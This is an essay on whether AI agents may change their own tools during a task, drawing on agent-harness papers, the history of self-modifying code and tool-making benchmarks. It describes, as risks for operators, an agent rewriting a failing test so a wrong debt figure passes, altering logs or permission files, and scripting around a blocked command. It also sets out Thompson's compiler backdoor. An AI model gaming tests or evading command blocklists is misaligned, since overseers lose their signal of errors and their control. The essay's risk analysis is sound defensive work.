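# Should AI agents be allowed to change their own tools during a task?

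## What an agent's tools are and what it means to change them

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions. The model by itself only produces text. To open a file, query a database or run a calculation, it needs tools, which are pieces of software it can call by name. Many tools are ordinary files on the computer where the agent works, and an agent with permission to write files can rewrite them during a task. The people who run agents, called operators, have to decide whether to allow this.

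### The loop

An agent's harness is the program around its model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the equation "agent = model + harness", so the harness includes the loop, the tools and the safety controls. Some writers reserve the older word "scaffold" for the parts that exist before the agent starts work, such as its instructions and list of tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the two are not separate in practice, because a running harness keeps reassembling and extending the scaffold.

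*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and what the user wanted is often the files changed along the way, with the closing message only confirming the work.

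Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". (A test is a small program that runs a piece of software and checks the result.) The agent might use its tools to run the tests, read the errors, search for the source files involved, read and edit those files, and run the tests again.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a single call as

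Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

Here d is the tool, u is the arguments the model passes to it, and s is the state of the environment before the call. The call returns feedback f, which the model reads, and leaves the environment in a new state s′. In this notation, the set of tools stays the same from step to step while s changes. This is a simplification for an agent that can write files, because some of its tools are files and therefore part of s, so a call to one tool can change another. The same survey covers systems that deliberately write new tools or revise tool descriptions while they work.

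### The parts of a tool

A tool's implementation is the code that runs when the tool is called, and its definition is what the model sees. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used standard, a definition contains a name, a description, an input format and, optionally, an output format. The example tool there, `get_weather`, has a one-line description and one required input, the location as text.

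The model uses that definition to choose and call the tool. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the implementation normally stays outside the text the model reads. If someone changes the code but not the definition, the model keeps calling the tool as before but gets different results. If someone changes only the description, the code works as before, but the model may call it in different situations or with different arguments.

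A tool also has dependencies in both directions. The table-reading script below needs a library for opening documents, and other programs need the script. Wei and colleagues record each tool's callers, and they treat a collection of tools as valid only if every called tool exists and every call fits the format that tool accepts.

Configuration settings can also change what a tool does, or whether the agent has it, without changing the tool's code. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts configuration as part of the harness, alongside prompts, code and tool descriptions. In Codex, a text file in the user's home folder lists outside services whose tools the agent may call, so editing a few lines can give the agent a tool or take one away.

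Those outside services usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking AI applications to tools and data. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use one kind of socket. A separate program, called the server, provides the tools. The harness gets the list of tools from the server, passes their definitions to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results. The agent usually can't edit the tools' implementation, which may be on another company's computer.

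The owner of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can edit the tools it supplies, and the protocol lets the server announce in the middle of a conversation that its list of tools has changed. A supplied tool can therefore change during a task without any action by the agent. Bolin adds that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, so MCP tools have to provide their own safeguards. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

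A skill is a different kind of equipment, which the Agent Skills standard describes as a folder containing a file of written instructions, `SKILL.md`, and often scripts and reference material. At the start of a session, the agent sees only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions only if the skill looks relevant. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), the name and description take up about 50 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the full instructions about 500.

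An agent that can write files can edit a skill as easily as any other document, and the designers had this in mind. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes future agents that "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". The effect of editing a skill's instructions is harder to predict than the effect of editing a script, because the model interprets the instructions, perhaps a little differently each time, while a script normally does the same thing when given the same input.

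### A script that reads the wrong column

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that reports the company's debt each quarter. A test fails because the third-quarter figure is wrong. The agent traces the fault to a table-reading script that the company gave it. The finance team's monthly reports also use this script. The script miscounts columns when two of them share a merged heading, so it returns the wrong column.

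Wei and colleagues use nearly the same fault as an illustration, with made-up numbers. Their table extractor should return 16,415 for the third quarter but returns 16,174, so a rise of 187 since the first quarter comes out as a fall of 54. Such a fault can go unnoticed in a shared script for a long time because the wrong number is believable and no error message appears.

The agent can work around the fault by leaving the script alone and adding a correction to its own code, such as "ask for the next column along". This changes nothing outside the task, and nobody else notices, but the fault remains for the next user to discover. In the example from Wei and colleagues, three separate skills each contain their own correction for the same defect. Such corrections cause new errors when someone eventually repairs the script, because a program that still adds one to the column number will then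 read the wrong column.

The agent can instead write its own table reader. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that did much the same, writing a small analyser for a library-catalogue file format and keeping it in a temporary folder. No one else calls the new script, so the main risk is that a fault in it could make the agent's own result wrong. If the agent leaves the file behind, the company also has two scripts for the same job and no note on which to trust.

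Editing the supplied script fixes the fault at its source, but it also immediately changes how the script behaves for the finance team, whether or not they know about the edit. Wei and colleagues distinguish a patch, which repairs the implementation but keeps the same inputs and outputs, from a change to the interface. In their example of an interface change, the repaired extractor takes column names instead of column numbers, so every caller has to change with it. They say a patch requires no changes elsewhere, but this is true only for callers that rely on what the script is supposed to do. A monthly report that already corrects for the fault relies on what the script actually does, so even a flawless patch will break it.

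Finally, the agent can change the test, either by entering the wrong figure as the expected one or by deleting the check. The test run then succeeds, but the debt report is still wrong, and people who rely on a successful run to decide whether to publish have lost their only signal of the error. Tests do contain mistakes, and correcting them is legitimate. The problem is that the agent whose work is being tested decides whether the test is mistaken.

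### Task-local, supplied and oversight tools

The example contains one of each of the three kinds of tool that an operator needs to tell apart. The reader that the agent writes for itself is a task-local tool, which the agent makes during a task for use in that task. The company's script is a supplied tool, which the agent received from its operator or a third party. The test is an oversight tool, which measures, records or restrains the agent. All three could be forty-line Python files, but they differ in who relies on them and for what.

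Besides tests, oversight tools include logs and permission lists. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each session, with every tool call and its result, as a plain text file in the user's home folder, and a settings file in the project can list commands the agent may run without asking. Both files are on the same machine as the work, so an agent that can write anywhere on that machine can change them unless something prevents it. This is why operators make some locations protected paths.

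The tools an agent uses to check its own work deserve a separate category because a mistake in them hides other mistakes. If the agent builds a faulty table reader, a test may catch the fault, but there is no comparable check on the test itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from a study called *Who Grades the Grader?* that revised its own evaluation functions along with its skills, using a fixed set of reference judgments to keep the evaluator from drifting. Without those references, the process could produce an evaluator that passed everything, even while scores on the tasks looked satisfactory.

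A script that an agent writes for one task can later become a supplied tool. Staff at Anthropic noticed that Claude kept writing the same script to apply the company's styling to slides, so they asked it to save the script as a tool for itself. The script became part of a skill that later sessions use. Even if the code stays the same, an error in it now affects other people's slides, and an agent that edits it is changing a supplied tool.

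### Creating, editing and how long a change lasts

Editing a tool affects whatever already uses it, while a newly created tool has nothing depending on it yet. Zhou and colleagues list adding, revising and deleting tools separately when they compare systems. Live-SWE-agent, for example, adds and revises tools.

Creating a tool can amount to editing an old one if the new tool takes the old one's name, and a rule that permits "new tools only" would miss this. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and it advises harness builders to tell them apart, for example by adding the server's name as a prefix. On a command line, if a new script has the same name as an existing command and sits in a folder that the computer searches first, the computer runs the new script instead, even though the old file is unchanged.

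When to change a tool is a separate choice. Zhou and colleagues distinguish when an agent observes a problem, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it, and they sort systems by whether adoption comes within a task, after one task or after many. A change within the task can use fresh evidence, but there is little of it and it all comes from one run. Zhou and colleagues consider a provisional change appropriate during a task if its scope is narrow and its effects are reversible. After the task, the agent or a person can use the full record and the final test results. Halfway through the debt report, the agent has seen one table with a merged heading but none of the finance team's tables, and a successful test on this report is no evidence about those.

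A change made during a task can also outlast the task. The home-made reader disappears if the harness clears the temporary folder, but an edit to the shared script stays until somebody reverses it.

The amount of computation required also affects which changes agents make mid-task. Bolin explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only where the beginning of the prompt is identical to the previous one, and the tool definitions are near the beginning. Changing the list of tools in the middle of a long conversation therefore means repeating that computation. An agent can avoid this by writing a script and running it through its existing command-line tool. The script gives the agent a new tool but doesn't appear in the list of tools, where an operator might look for it.

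### Why the line is hard to draw

A rule against making tools is hard to define for an agent with a command line, and a complete ban would also ban programming. Anthropic states that Claude Code can run any command that its user could. Xia and colleagues define a custom tool as a script that the agent can execute in its environment, and their agent starts with only a command line. Under that definition, an agent that writes ten lines of code to count the rows in a file has made a tool. Writing and running short programs is most of what a coding agent does, and there is no separate "create a tool" function that the operator could switch off.

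It is also not always clear whether a file is a tool or the work itself. Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes to the program an agent is building from changes to the agent. Repairing the table-reading script is the job if the script belongs to the project the agent was told to repair, but the same edit changes the agent if the script is part of its own equipment. In many real projects, the script belongs to both. Tests raise the same problem, because a programmer who adds a feature normally updates the tests and will expect an agent to do the same.

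*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) suggests applying the rule to how agents use the code they write, rather than to whether they may write it. This code does not replace the harness that people designed around the agent, and the harness still governs which code the agent may execute, trust, keep, reuse or promote into later work. An operator who cannot sensibly forbid a scratch script can still stop it from overwriting a shared one, delete it when the task ends, or require a review before it enters a tool registry, the catalogue where other agents would find it.

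The operator has to decide which tools the agent may change, in what ways, how those changes are checked, and how long they last. A permission that leaves out any of these, such as "the agent may improve its tools as needed", covers deleting a test as well as writing a scratch script in a temporary folder.

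## What programmers learned from self-modifying code

Since the 1940s, programmers have had to decide what a running program may change about itself. The first computers that kept their programs in memory stored instructions as numbers alongside the data, so one instruction could overwrite another. Code that does this deliberately is called self-modifying code. Early programmers needed it. Later programmers mostly gave it up, then brought it back in a few forms with strict limits. Several of those limits would also make sense for an agent's tools.

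### Adding up a list on EDSAC

Early programmers needed self-modifying code to write loops. A computer is useful because it can repeat a few instructions many times, but each repetition usually has to work on a different number. In the early designs, an instruction contained the address of the memory location that held its number, so repeating the instruction unchanged would fetch the same number every time.

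Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946), proposed an operation that replaced only the address inside another instruction. This "partial substitution" let one sequence of instructions work on numbers anywhere in memory. Von Neumann's 1945 design for a computer called EDVAC already relied on code modification for loops and for choosing between branches. Haigh (2013) points out in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful* that the EDVAC design also limited code modification. One bit in each word of memory marked the word as program or data, and a program that wrote to an instruction could change only its address, so it could make an "add" fetch a different number but could not turn it into a "store".

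EDSAC, a computer that Cambridge University completed in 1949, shows how this worked in practice. Herbert (2022), in *Programming the EDSAC*, gives a program that adds the numbers 1 to 5, which sit in locations 15 to 19. In plain words, its loop is:

```
0   clear the accumulator (the register where sums are done)
1   add the running total
2   add the number in location 15        <- this line changes
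3   store the result as the running total
4   fetch line 2 as if it were a number
5   add 2 to it
6   write it back as the new line 2
7   subtract the end marker, "add the number in location 20"
8   if the result is negative, go back to line 0
```

Line 5 adds 2 because the last binary digit of an EDSAC instruction marks the length of the number it handles, so adding 2 raises the address by one. Each pass therefore runs a different line 2:

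| Pass | Line 2 during the pass | Number added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add location 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | add location 16 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | add location 17 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | add location 18 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | add location 19 | 5 | 15 |

After the fifth pass, line 2 reads "add location 20". This equals the end marker, so the subtraction gives zero and the loop stops with the right answer, 15. But the program in memory no longer matches the one on the paper tape. If someone restarts it without reloading the tape, it adds the end marker, which is an instruction, to the old total as though it were a number, and the answer is −16,329.

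The index register made all this unnecessary. It is a small store inside the processor whose value the machine adds to an address at the moment it uses the address. With an index register B, the same sum becomes:

```
0   set B and the total to 0
1   add the number in location 15 + B to the total
2   add 1 to B
3   if B is less than 5, go back to line 1
```

Line 1 stays the same on every pass, and only the register B changes. The Manchester Mark I had two such registers by April 1949. According to Lavington's *The Manchester Mark I and Atlas* (1977), its designers first wanted them so that a program could run from different places in memory, and soon saw that they could also modify addresses in general. EDSAC got one in 1953 (Linux Voice, *EDSAC, Dennis Wheeler and the Cambridge connection*).

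### Why the practice fell out of favour

Index registers removed the main reason for self-modifying code, and programmers had good reasons to avoid it. In the EDSAC loop's listing, line 2 is "add location 15", but the machine executes that instruction only on the first pass. To know what line 2 did when something went wrong, a programmer also needs to know how many passes had run. EDSAC's users had library routines that printed each instruction's code letter as it ran, or the contents of memory after a failure. With self-modifying code, such a record may be the only evidence of what the machine executed.

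Faults of this kind are also hard to reproduce. The restart error above disappears as soon as someone reloads the tape, which is the first thing many people would try. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this history to agents that modify themselves, and gives unpredictability as the main drawback of self-modifying code because it makes errors harder to find and raises security concerns.

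Self-modifying code was also difficult to share between programs. On EDSAC, even a subroutine, a piece of code that many programs reuse, had to modify itself. The calling program left a copy of one of its own instructions in the accumulator. The subroutine used this to calculate a jump back to the caller, then wrote that jump over its own last line. If a second program had entered the same copy of the subroutine before the first was done with it, it would have overwritten the jump back to the first program.

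That limitation mattered much more once many people used one computer at the same time. *Text Segments*, part of a commentary on the Unix operating system, describes how Unix kept "pure" code, which doesn't change while the program runs, in a separate segment of memory. Everyone who ran the same editor shared a single copy. This saved a lot of memory, but it required that nobody could change the shared copy, so Unix made the segment read-only during execution. The finance team's table-reading script is also a shared copy, but it lacks that protection.

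### Writable or executable, but not both

Making code read-only didn't stop attackers from adding their own. In a typical attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and diverts the program to instructions hidden in the data. This works because the processor executes whatever is in memory at the address it is sent to, including data that just arrived over the network.

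The remedy is a rule called W^X, which lets a page, the fixed-size block in which an operating system manages memory, be writable or executable but not both at once. Attackers can still get their data into memory, but the processor will not run it. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, adopted the rule for ordinary programs on four types of processor in May 2003, according to isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that reviews the system's defences. Larkin (2015), an OpenBSD developer who extended the rule inside the system's core, described his aim as correctness, with security as a welcome side effect.

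At first, OpenBSD's rule against memory that is both writable and executable was only a default. De Raadt (2003), OpenBSD's founder, explained on a security mailing list that a program could override it by requesting memory with both permissions. OpenBSD allowed this exception for years because many useful programs needed it, but an attacker could also trick a program into requesting it. In 2016, de Raadt made the system refuse such requests by default.

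Other designers made the rule stricter. In 2000, a set of security patches called PaX had already stopped programs from making executable pages writable again, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Mandatory W^X in userland*. In 2017, Microsoft added an option to Windows that stops unsigned writable pages from becoming executable. (A signature is cryptographic proof of who approved the code.) These stricter versions prevent a program from running code it has just written, which the basic rule allows once the program switches the page's permission.

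### Write, seal, execute

Just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program is running, needed an exception most. Every major web browser contains such a compiler. A web page's programs arrive as JavaScript text. The browser can interpret this text step by step, which is slow, or translate the parts that run most often into machine code that the processor runs directly.

Under the write-or-execute rule, the process has these steps:

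1. The browser counts how often each function runs and picks out a busy one.
2. Its compiler translates the function and writes the machine code into a page that is writable but not executable.
3. The browser asks the operating system to seal the page, which makes it executable and no longer writable.
4. The processor runs the new code.
5. If the code needs a change, the browser makes the page writable again, which also stops anything from running there, then edits the code and seals the page once more.

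De Mooij explains in *W^X JIT-code enabled in Firefox* that almost all just-in-time compilers, including the one in Firefox, used to keep their code in pages that were writable and executable at the same time. These compilers often patch code they have already written, for example to store the result of a lookup so that the next one is faster, and permanently writable pages made this fast. He changed Firefox so that no page of compiled code is ever writable and executable at the same time. In an early trial that engineers at Mozilla discussed, the score on one benchmark fell 2.1%, from 13,320 to 13,038, though they warned that other workloads might slow down more.

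Sealing a page controls when code can change, but the code may still be wrong. If the compiler has a bug, the browser will seal and run a faulty translation. Ritter, de Mooij and Hansen (2020), in *Inspecting Just-in-Time Compiled JavaScript*, noted that the security of these compilers had attracted attention for a decade. The risk is manageable largely because the compiler stays the same while it works. Its developers can run it on many thousands of programs, check that the compiled code gives the same results as the slow interpreter, and fix each bug once for all users. The browser also keeps the original JavaScript, so it can throw away a doubtful translation and make another.

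### Replacing code in a running telephone system

Just-in-time compilers change a program's form but are supposed to preserve what it does. Erlang, a programming language from the telecommunications company Ericsson, lets engineers change what a program does while it runs. Ericsson needed to upgrade telephone switches without dropping calls, as cloudstreet-dev's *Hot Code Reloading* recounts.

Erlang replaces code one module at a time, where a module is a file of related functions. Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Reference Manual* sets out the rules. Suppose a telephone switch handles each call in a separate process, and all of these processes run version 1 of a module called `m`. When an engineer loads version 2, it becomes the "current" code and version 1 becomes the "old" code, but both stay in memory and can run. A process in the middle of a call continues to run version 1.

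A process moves to version 2 when it calls a function by its full name, including the module. In the manual's example, the process waits for messages in a function called `loop`. After an ordinary message, it calls `loop()`, which keeps it on the version it is already running. If it receives the message `code_switch`, it calls `m:loop()`, which always runs the current version. The programmer therefore chooses when the process switches, and can have it switch between two messages, when no work is half finished.

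Erlang keeps at most two versions of a module. If an engineer loads version 3, the system deletes version 1 and terminates any process still running it. An operator who leaves an old version in use needs to know which processes still use it, because the next upgrade will terminate them.

A module can also name a function that must run successfully before the new version becomes current. If that function fails, Erlang discards the new code and keeps the existing version in service. Before release 19 of Erlang, however, a failed check still demoted the working version to "old", so processes could no longer reach any working version by its full name. The check also covers only what its author thought of. A module that loads correctly but bills every call at the wrong rate would pass, so engineers still have to test new versions before loading them.

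Erlang also protects some code from being replaced. According to Erlang/OTP's *code(3)*, the code server, which loads modules, does not reload anything from directories marked as "sticky", although whoever starts the system can turn this protection off. The framework for upgrading a complete release can also downgrade it, so engineers can plan how to reverse a change before they make it.

### Viruses that rewrite themselves

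Some programmers valued self-modifying code because it is hard to recognise. Early antivirus programs searched files for byte sequences from known viruses. A virus could encrypt most of its code, but it still needed a short unencrypted routine to decrypt the rest, and scanners could search for that routine. A polymorphic virus writes the routine differently in every copy without changing what the routine does. Mark Washburn wrote the first known example, called 1260, in 1990.

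Antivirus makers responded by running suspicious programs in an isolated environment, where the virus would decrypt itself, and examining the decrypted code. Agents create a mild version of the same problem without any hostile intent. A list of forbidden commands blocks only the commands on it, and an agent that finds one blocked may write a script with the same effect to finish its task.

### Thompson's compiler

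The most influential warning about tools that make other tools came from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. His *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed in three stages how a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into machine code, could corrupt the programs it translates without leaving a trace in any source code.

Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Writing one is a well-known puzzle, and Thompson needed such a program because it can contain any amount of additional code and reproduce that too.

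The second stage relies on the C compiler being written in C, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Thompson's example is the symbol `\v`, which stands for the vertical tab character. To add support for this symbol, a programmer first writes into the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11, and compiles it. From then on the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the compiled version already contains the number. Every later compiler inherits the number 11, even though it no longer appears in the source.

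In the third stage, Thompson used the same method to pass on a back door. He added two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password that Thompson knew, as well as each user's own. The other recognised the source of the compiler and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. He then compiled this source, installed the result and deleted both pieces from the source. The source of both programs now showed nothing wrong, but every new compiler would still contain the two pieces and add the back door to every new login program.

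Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Almost nobody can follow this literally, since it would also rule out other people's processors. According to *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his organisation. A colleague reportedly noticed it only because a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

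A reader's note in an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture points to a later countermeasure that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The investigator translates the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match, byte for byte, the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source, so any difference needs to be explained.

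Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, applied Thompson's argument to agents after an experiment with a similar structure. He gave Claude Code a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, and it wrote a working program. He then gave the same specification to the new agent, which wrote a second working version of itself. If F stands for the act of implementing a specification s, the two steps are:

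agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs by hand against the specification. He warns that a compromised model could affect every program in such a chain, and that nobody can read a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as they would read source code. He advises keeping to one exact version of the model, running the generation in a controlled environment and keeping full records.

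The second-compiler test works poorly here, because two models will write different programs from the same specification even when nobody has tampered with either model. Monperrus suggests comparing how independently written versions behave, but to find ambiguities in the specification. Such a comparison would miss a secret password unless a test happened to try it.

### What carries over to agents

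The history of the index register suggests that an operator should first ask why an agent needs to edit a tool at all. EDSAC's programmers rewrote instructions because, before the index register, they had no other way to vary an address. Similarly, a table-reading script with a column number written into its code may need editing for each new table, while one that takes the column heading as an input can read many tables unchanged. Settings can let an agent change one part of a tool and nothing else, much as von Neumann's 1945 design let a program change only the address field of an instruction.

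The practice of making code read-only before running it also works for agents' tools, but the write-or-execute memory rule doesn't enforce it for scripts. When an agent runs a Python script, the processor executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data. The agent can therefore write a script and run it a second later, even on a computer that applies the rule strictly. An operator who wants a similar separation has to apply it to files, for example by having the harness save each new version of a tool as read-only before the agent can call it. With Erlang's method, the finance team can then keep using the old table reader while the agent uses the new one, and each user can switch at a suitable time.

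An altered instruction on EDSAC existed only in memory, while an agent's edit usually changes a text file, which a person can compare with the previous version. The harness can also record when the edit happened and what the agent did next. This makes faults much easier to trace than they were on EDSAC, provided that the agent can't alter the record.

The comparison with just-in-time compilers is much weaker. A compiler translates the program it receives without changing what that program does, and its developers can test it for years before anyone relies on it. An agent's output has no such fixed relation to its input. Xia and colleagues told their agent that the tools it created could serve any purpose, and they observe that an agent is itself software, so it can modify itself like any other code. *Agentic Large Language Models* counts this open-endedness as a benefit because a fixed algorithm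 no longer limits how far the agent can improve, and adds that the procedure for making changes can also be changed.

Testing a model on a thousand past edits can show how often it makes mistakes, which helps in deciding how much freedom to give it, but not whether the next edit will be correct or even what kind of edit it will be. The agent may repair a column count or rewrite the test that checks the count. Developers of a just-in-time compiler can mostly check the generator, but with an agent someone also has to check the individual edits.

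## How much agents gain by making and revising tools

Researchers usually measure how much agent-made tools help by running the same model on the same tasks with and without them. The gain ranges from almost nothing to most of the agent's score, and depends largely on what the agent could already do.

### The first tool-making systems

In 2023, language models often made mistakes when they worked through long calculations in prose, whereas a short program does the arithmetic reliably. Three projects that year had models write such programs as tools.

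In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM, 2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues split the work between two models. An expensive model wrote a Python function from a few examples of one type of problem and tested it. A cheaper model then called the function on later problems of the same type, so the expensive model had to work out the method only once.

In CREATOR, by Qian, Han and colleagues (2023), the model first wrote a general function for the method, then a few lines of code that called the function with the numbers in the question. If the program failed, the model received the error message and tried to correct the code.

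Voyager, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), played the video game Minecraft. The model wrote small programs for actions such as mining ore and saved the working ones in a library so that later programs could call them.

Newer agents have largely replaced all three. A current model with a command line can write a script, run it, read the error and rewrite it without a special procedure for each stage. Recent systems also combine features that the early ones had separately. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that files a "build ticket" when it needs a tool that doesn't exist. A separate loop then writes the tool and a test script, runs both in an isolated environment and has another model review the code. If the tool fails, the loop tries again. The debugging stays out of the main task's prompt, and the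 finished tool goes into a library. Between tasks, another process merges duplicates and removes tools that often fail or that the agent rarely uses.

### How Live-SWE-agent works

Live-SWE-agent, from November 2025, provides the most direct evidence on tools that an agent makes in the middle of a task. Xia and colleagues built it on mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. They left the loop alone and changed only the text that the model receives. A run goes like this:

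1. The harness gives the model a project's code, a description of a bug and instructions for making tools.
2. The model replies with a short explanation and exactly one command.
3. To make a tool, the model uses a command to write a Python script to a file. It can run the script with a later command, and rewrite it if it doesn't work well.
4. The harness returns the output of each command, and adds a request to reflect on the steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help.
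5. The loop continues until the model submits its fix, or reaches a limit of 250 steps or $3.

The instructions strongly encourage tool-making. They tell the agent to make at least a simple editing tool and to have its tools print informative messages. The reflection request adds that the agent shouldn't rule out a tool just because basic commands can do the same job. The instructions also forbid changes to tests and configuration files, but the agent has a full command line and could still change them.

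The editing tool shows why a script can be better than a standard command. Programmers often use a command called `sed` to replace text. If the text isn't in the file, `sed` changes nothing but still reports success, and the agent may carry on as though it had fixed the bug. The agent's own editing tool reports whether the replacement happened.

A search tool that the agent wrote saves steps. It skips folders that rarely matter, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 matches. Standard commands can do the same, but only with a long string of options that is easy to get wrong. Agents without the tool often took several steps to complete one search, and every step adds text to the prompt.

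Xia and colleagues decided against having the agent make all its tools at the start because it often can't tell what it needs until it has looked into the problem. For example, nothing in the bug description made the need for the analyser for library-catalogue files obvious. They also observed that agents often revise their tools during a task, but did not measure what the revisions add.

### Results on 500 problems

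Xia and colleagues tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that human developers had checked for clear descriptions. The table shows their percentages as numbers of problems.

| Model | Solved by mini-SWE-agent | Solved by Live-SWE-agent | Extra problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 299 (59.8%) | 315 (63.0%) | 16 | $0.04 → $0.05 |
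| GPT-5 | 325 (65.0%) | 342 (68.4%) | 17 | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 353 (70.6%) | 377 (75.4%) | 24 | $0.56 → $0.68 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the extra cost was 12 cents per problem, or $60 for the whole set. That is $2.50 for each additional problem solved, which is very little compared with the cost of a programmer's time. GPT-5 cost slightly less to run than before, because one call to a custom tool sometimes replaced several commands.

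The gain of 4.8 points is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Both agents worked on the same 500 problems, so the difference depends only on problems that one agent solved and the other didn't. For example, Live-SWE-agent's 24 extra solutions could come from 42 problems that only it solved and 18 that only mini-SWE-agent solved. This makes the comparison more precise than one using separate random samples of 500 problems, where the margin of error would be about 5.5 points and the true gain could be zero. If the agents' outcomes differed on fewer than about 150 problems, luck alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. Fewer than 150 seems likely, because both agents used the same model. All three models also improved, which is further evidence of a real gain.

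Xia and colleagues reused published results for the older agent where they could, instead of running both agents side by side, so differences in the set-up may account for part of the gap.

They also compared Live-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, which has good tools from the start. SWE-agent has about 7,000 lines of code, including tools its developers designed by hand for viewing and editing files. On 731 harder problems from SWE-Bench Pro, with the same model, SWE-agent solved 43.6% and Live-SWE-agent 45.8%. The difference is about 16 problems, well within the margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the agent's improvised tools did about as well as a carefully engineered set. Letting an agent make its own tools therefore saves its developers work, but an operator whose agent already has good tools should expect a smaller gain than the first comparison suggests.

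### The 50-problem ablation

Xia and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes.

| Version | Problems solved | Tools made per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No tool-making instructions | 31 (62%) | 0 |
| Instructions at the start only | 32 (64%) | 2.92 |
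| Instructions and a reflection request after every step | 38 (76%) | 3.28 |

The 14-point gap between the first and last versions is a net difference of only seven problems. It would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the last version failed at most one problem that the first version solved. The 12 points that the reflection request appears to add are a net difference of six problems, which would be significant only if every problem solved without the request was also solved with it.

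On the full set of 500 problems, which gives a better estimate, the same comparison shows a gain of 4.8 points, about a third as much. GPT-5-Mini's results also show that small samples can mislead. With tool-making, it solved 29 of these 50 problems instead of 30, but it did better on all 500.

It is also unclear whether tools produced the improvement. When told at the start to make tools, the agent made almost three per problem but solved only one more problem in total. When also asked to reflect after every command, it solved six more, while making only about one extra tool for every three problems. Xia and colleagues think the request reminded the agent to design tools that suited the particular problem. But stopping to consider its work could help an agent even if it never made a tool. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test a version that asks for reflection without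 mentioning tools.

The "no tool-making" version could still write scripts. It had the same command line and could create files, and its standard instructions recommended writing a script to reproduce the bug. So the experiment compares an agent encouraged to make tools with one that isn't, and doesn't show what would happen if an operator prohibited scripts. A ban would probably lower performance more than removing the encouragement does, since the agent would also lose the scripts it writes without encouragement.

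The clearest result in the ablation is that GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model that Xia and colleagues tried, went from solving 22 of 50 problems to solving 7 (44% to 14%). Even on the least favourable assumption about which problems changed, a drop this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Its logs show that the model failed to understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

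Larger models gained from the same instructions. GPT-5 solved four more problems, and two other Claude models solved two and three more. Each gain is too small to mean much alone, but together with GPT-5-Nano's sharp decline, they suggest that an operator who runs a small model to save money shouldn't copy tool-making instructions that worked for a large one.

### When the agent has no other way to do the task

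New tools can make an enormous difference to agents that start with much less than a command line. *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins with web search as its only tool. It divides a task into parts and looks in its library for a suitable tool for each part. If it finds none, it writes a specification, searches the web for documentation and writes the tool. After the task, the system tests its new tools, corrects those that fail and saves the results.

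Cheng and colleagues tested this system with and without the ability to create tools, using the same model, GPT-5-chat, on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Full system | Without tool creation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | General assistant questions | 166 | 76.31 | 21.69 | 54.62 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 73.33 | 60.00 | 13.33 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 76.70 | 66.67 | 10.03 |
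| TravelPlanner | Planning trips within constraints | 1,000 | 59.25 | 57.15 | 2.10 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | 500 | 60.80 | 59.50 | 1.30 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Questions that need several documents | 500 | 82.00 | 81.50 | 0.50 |
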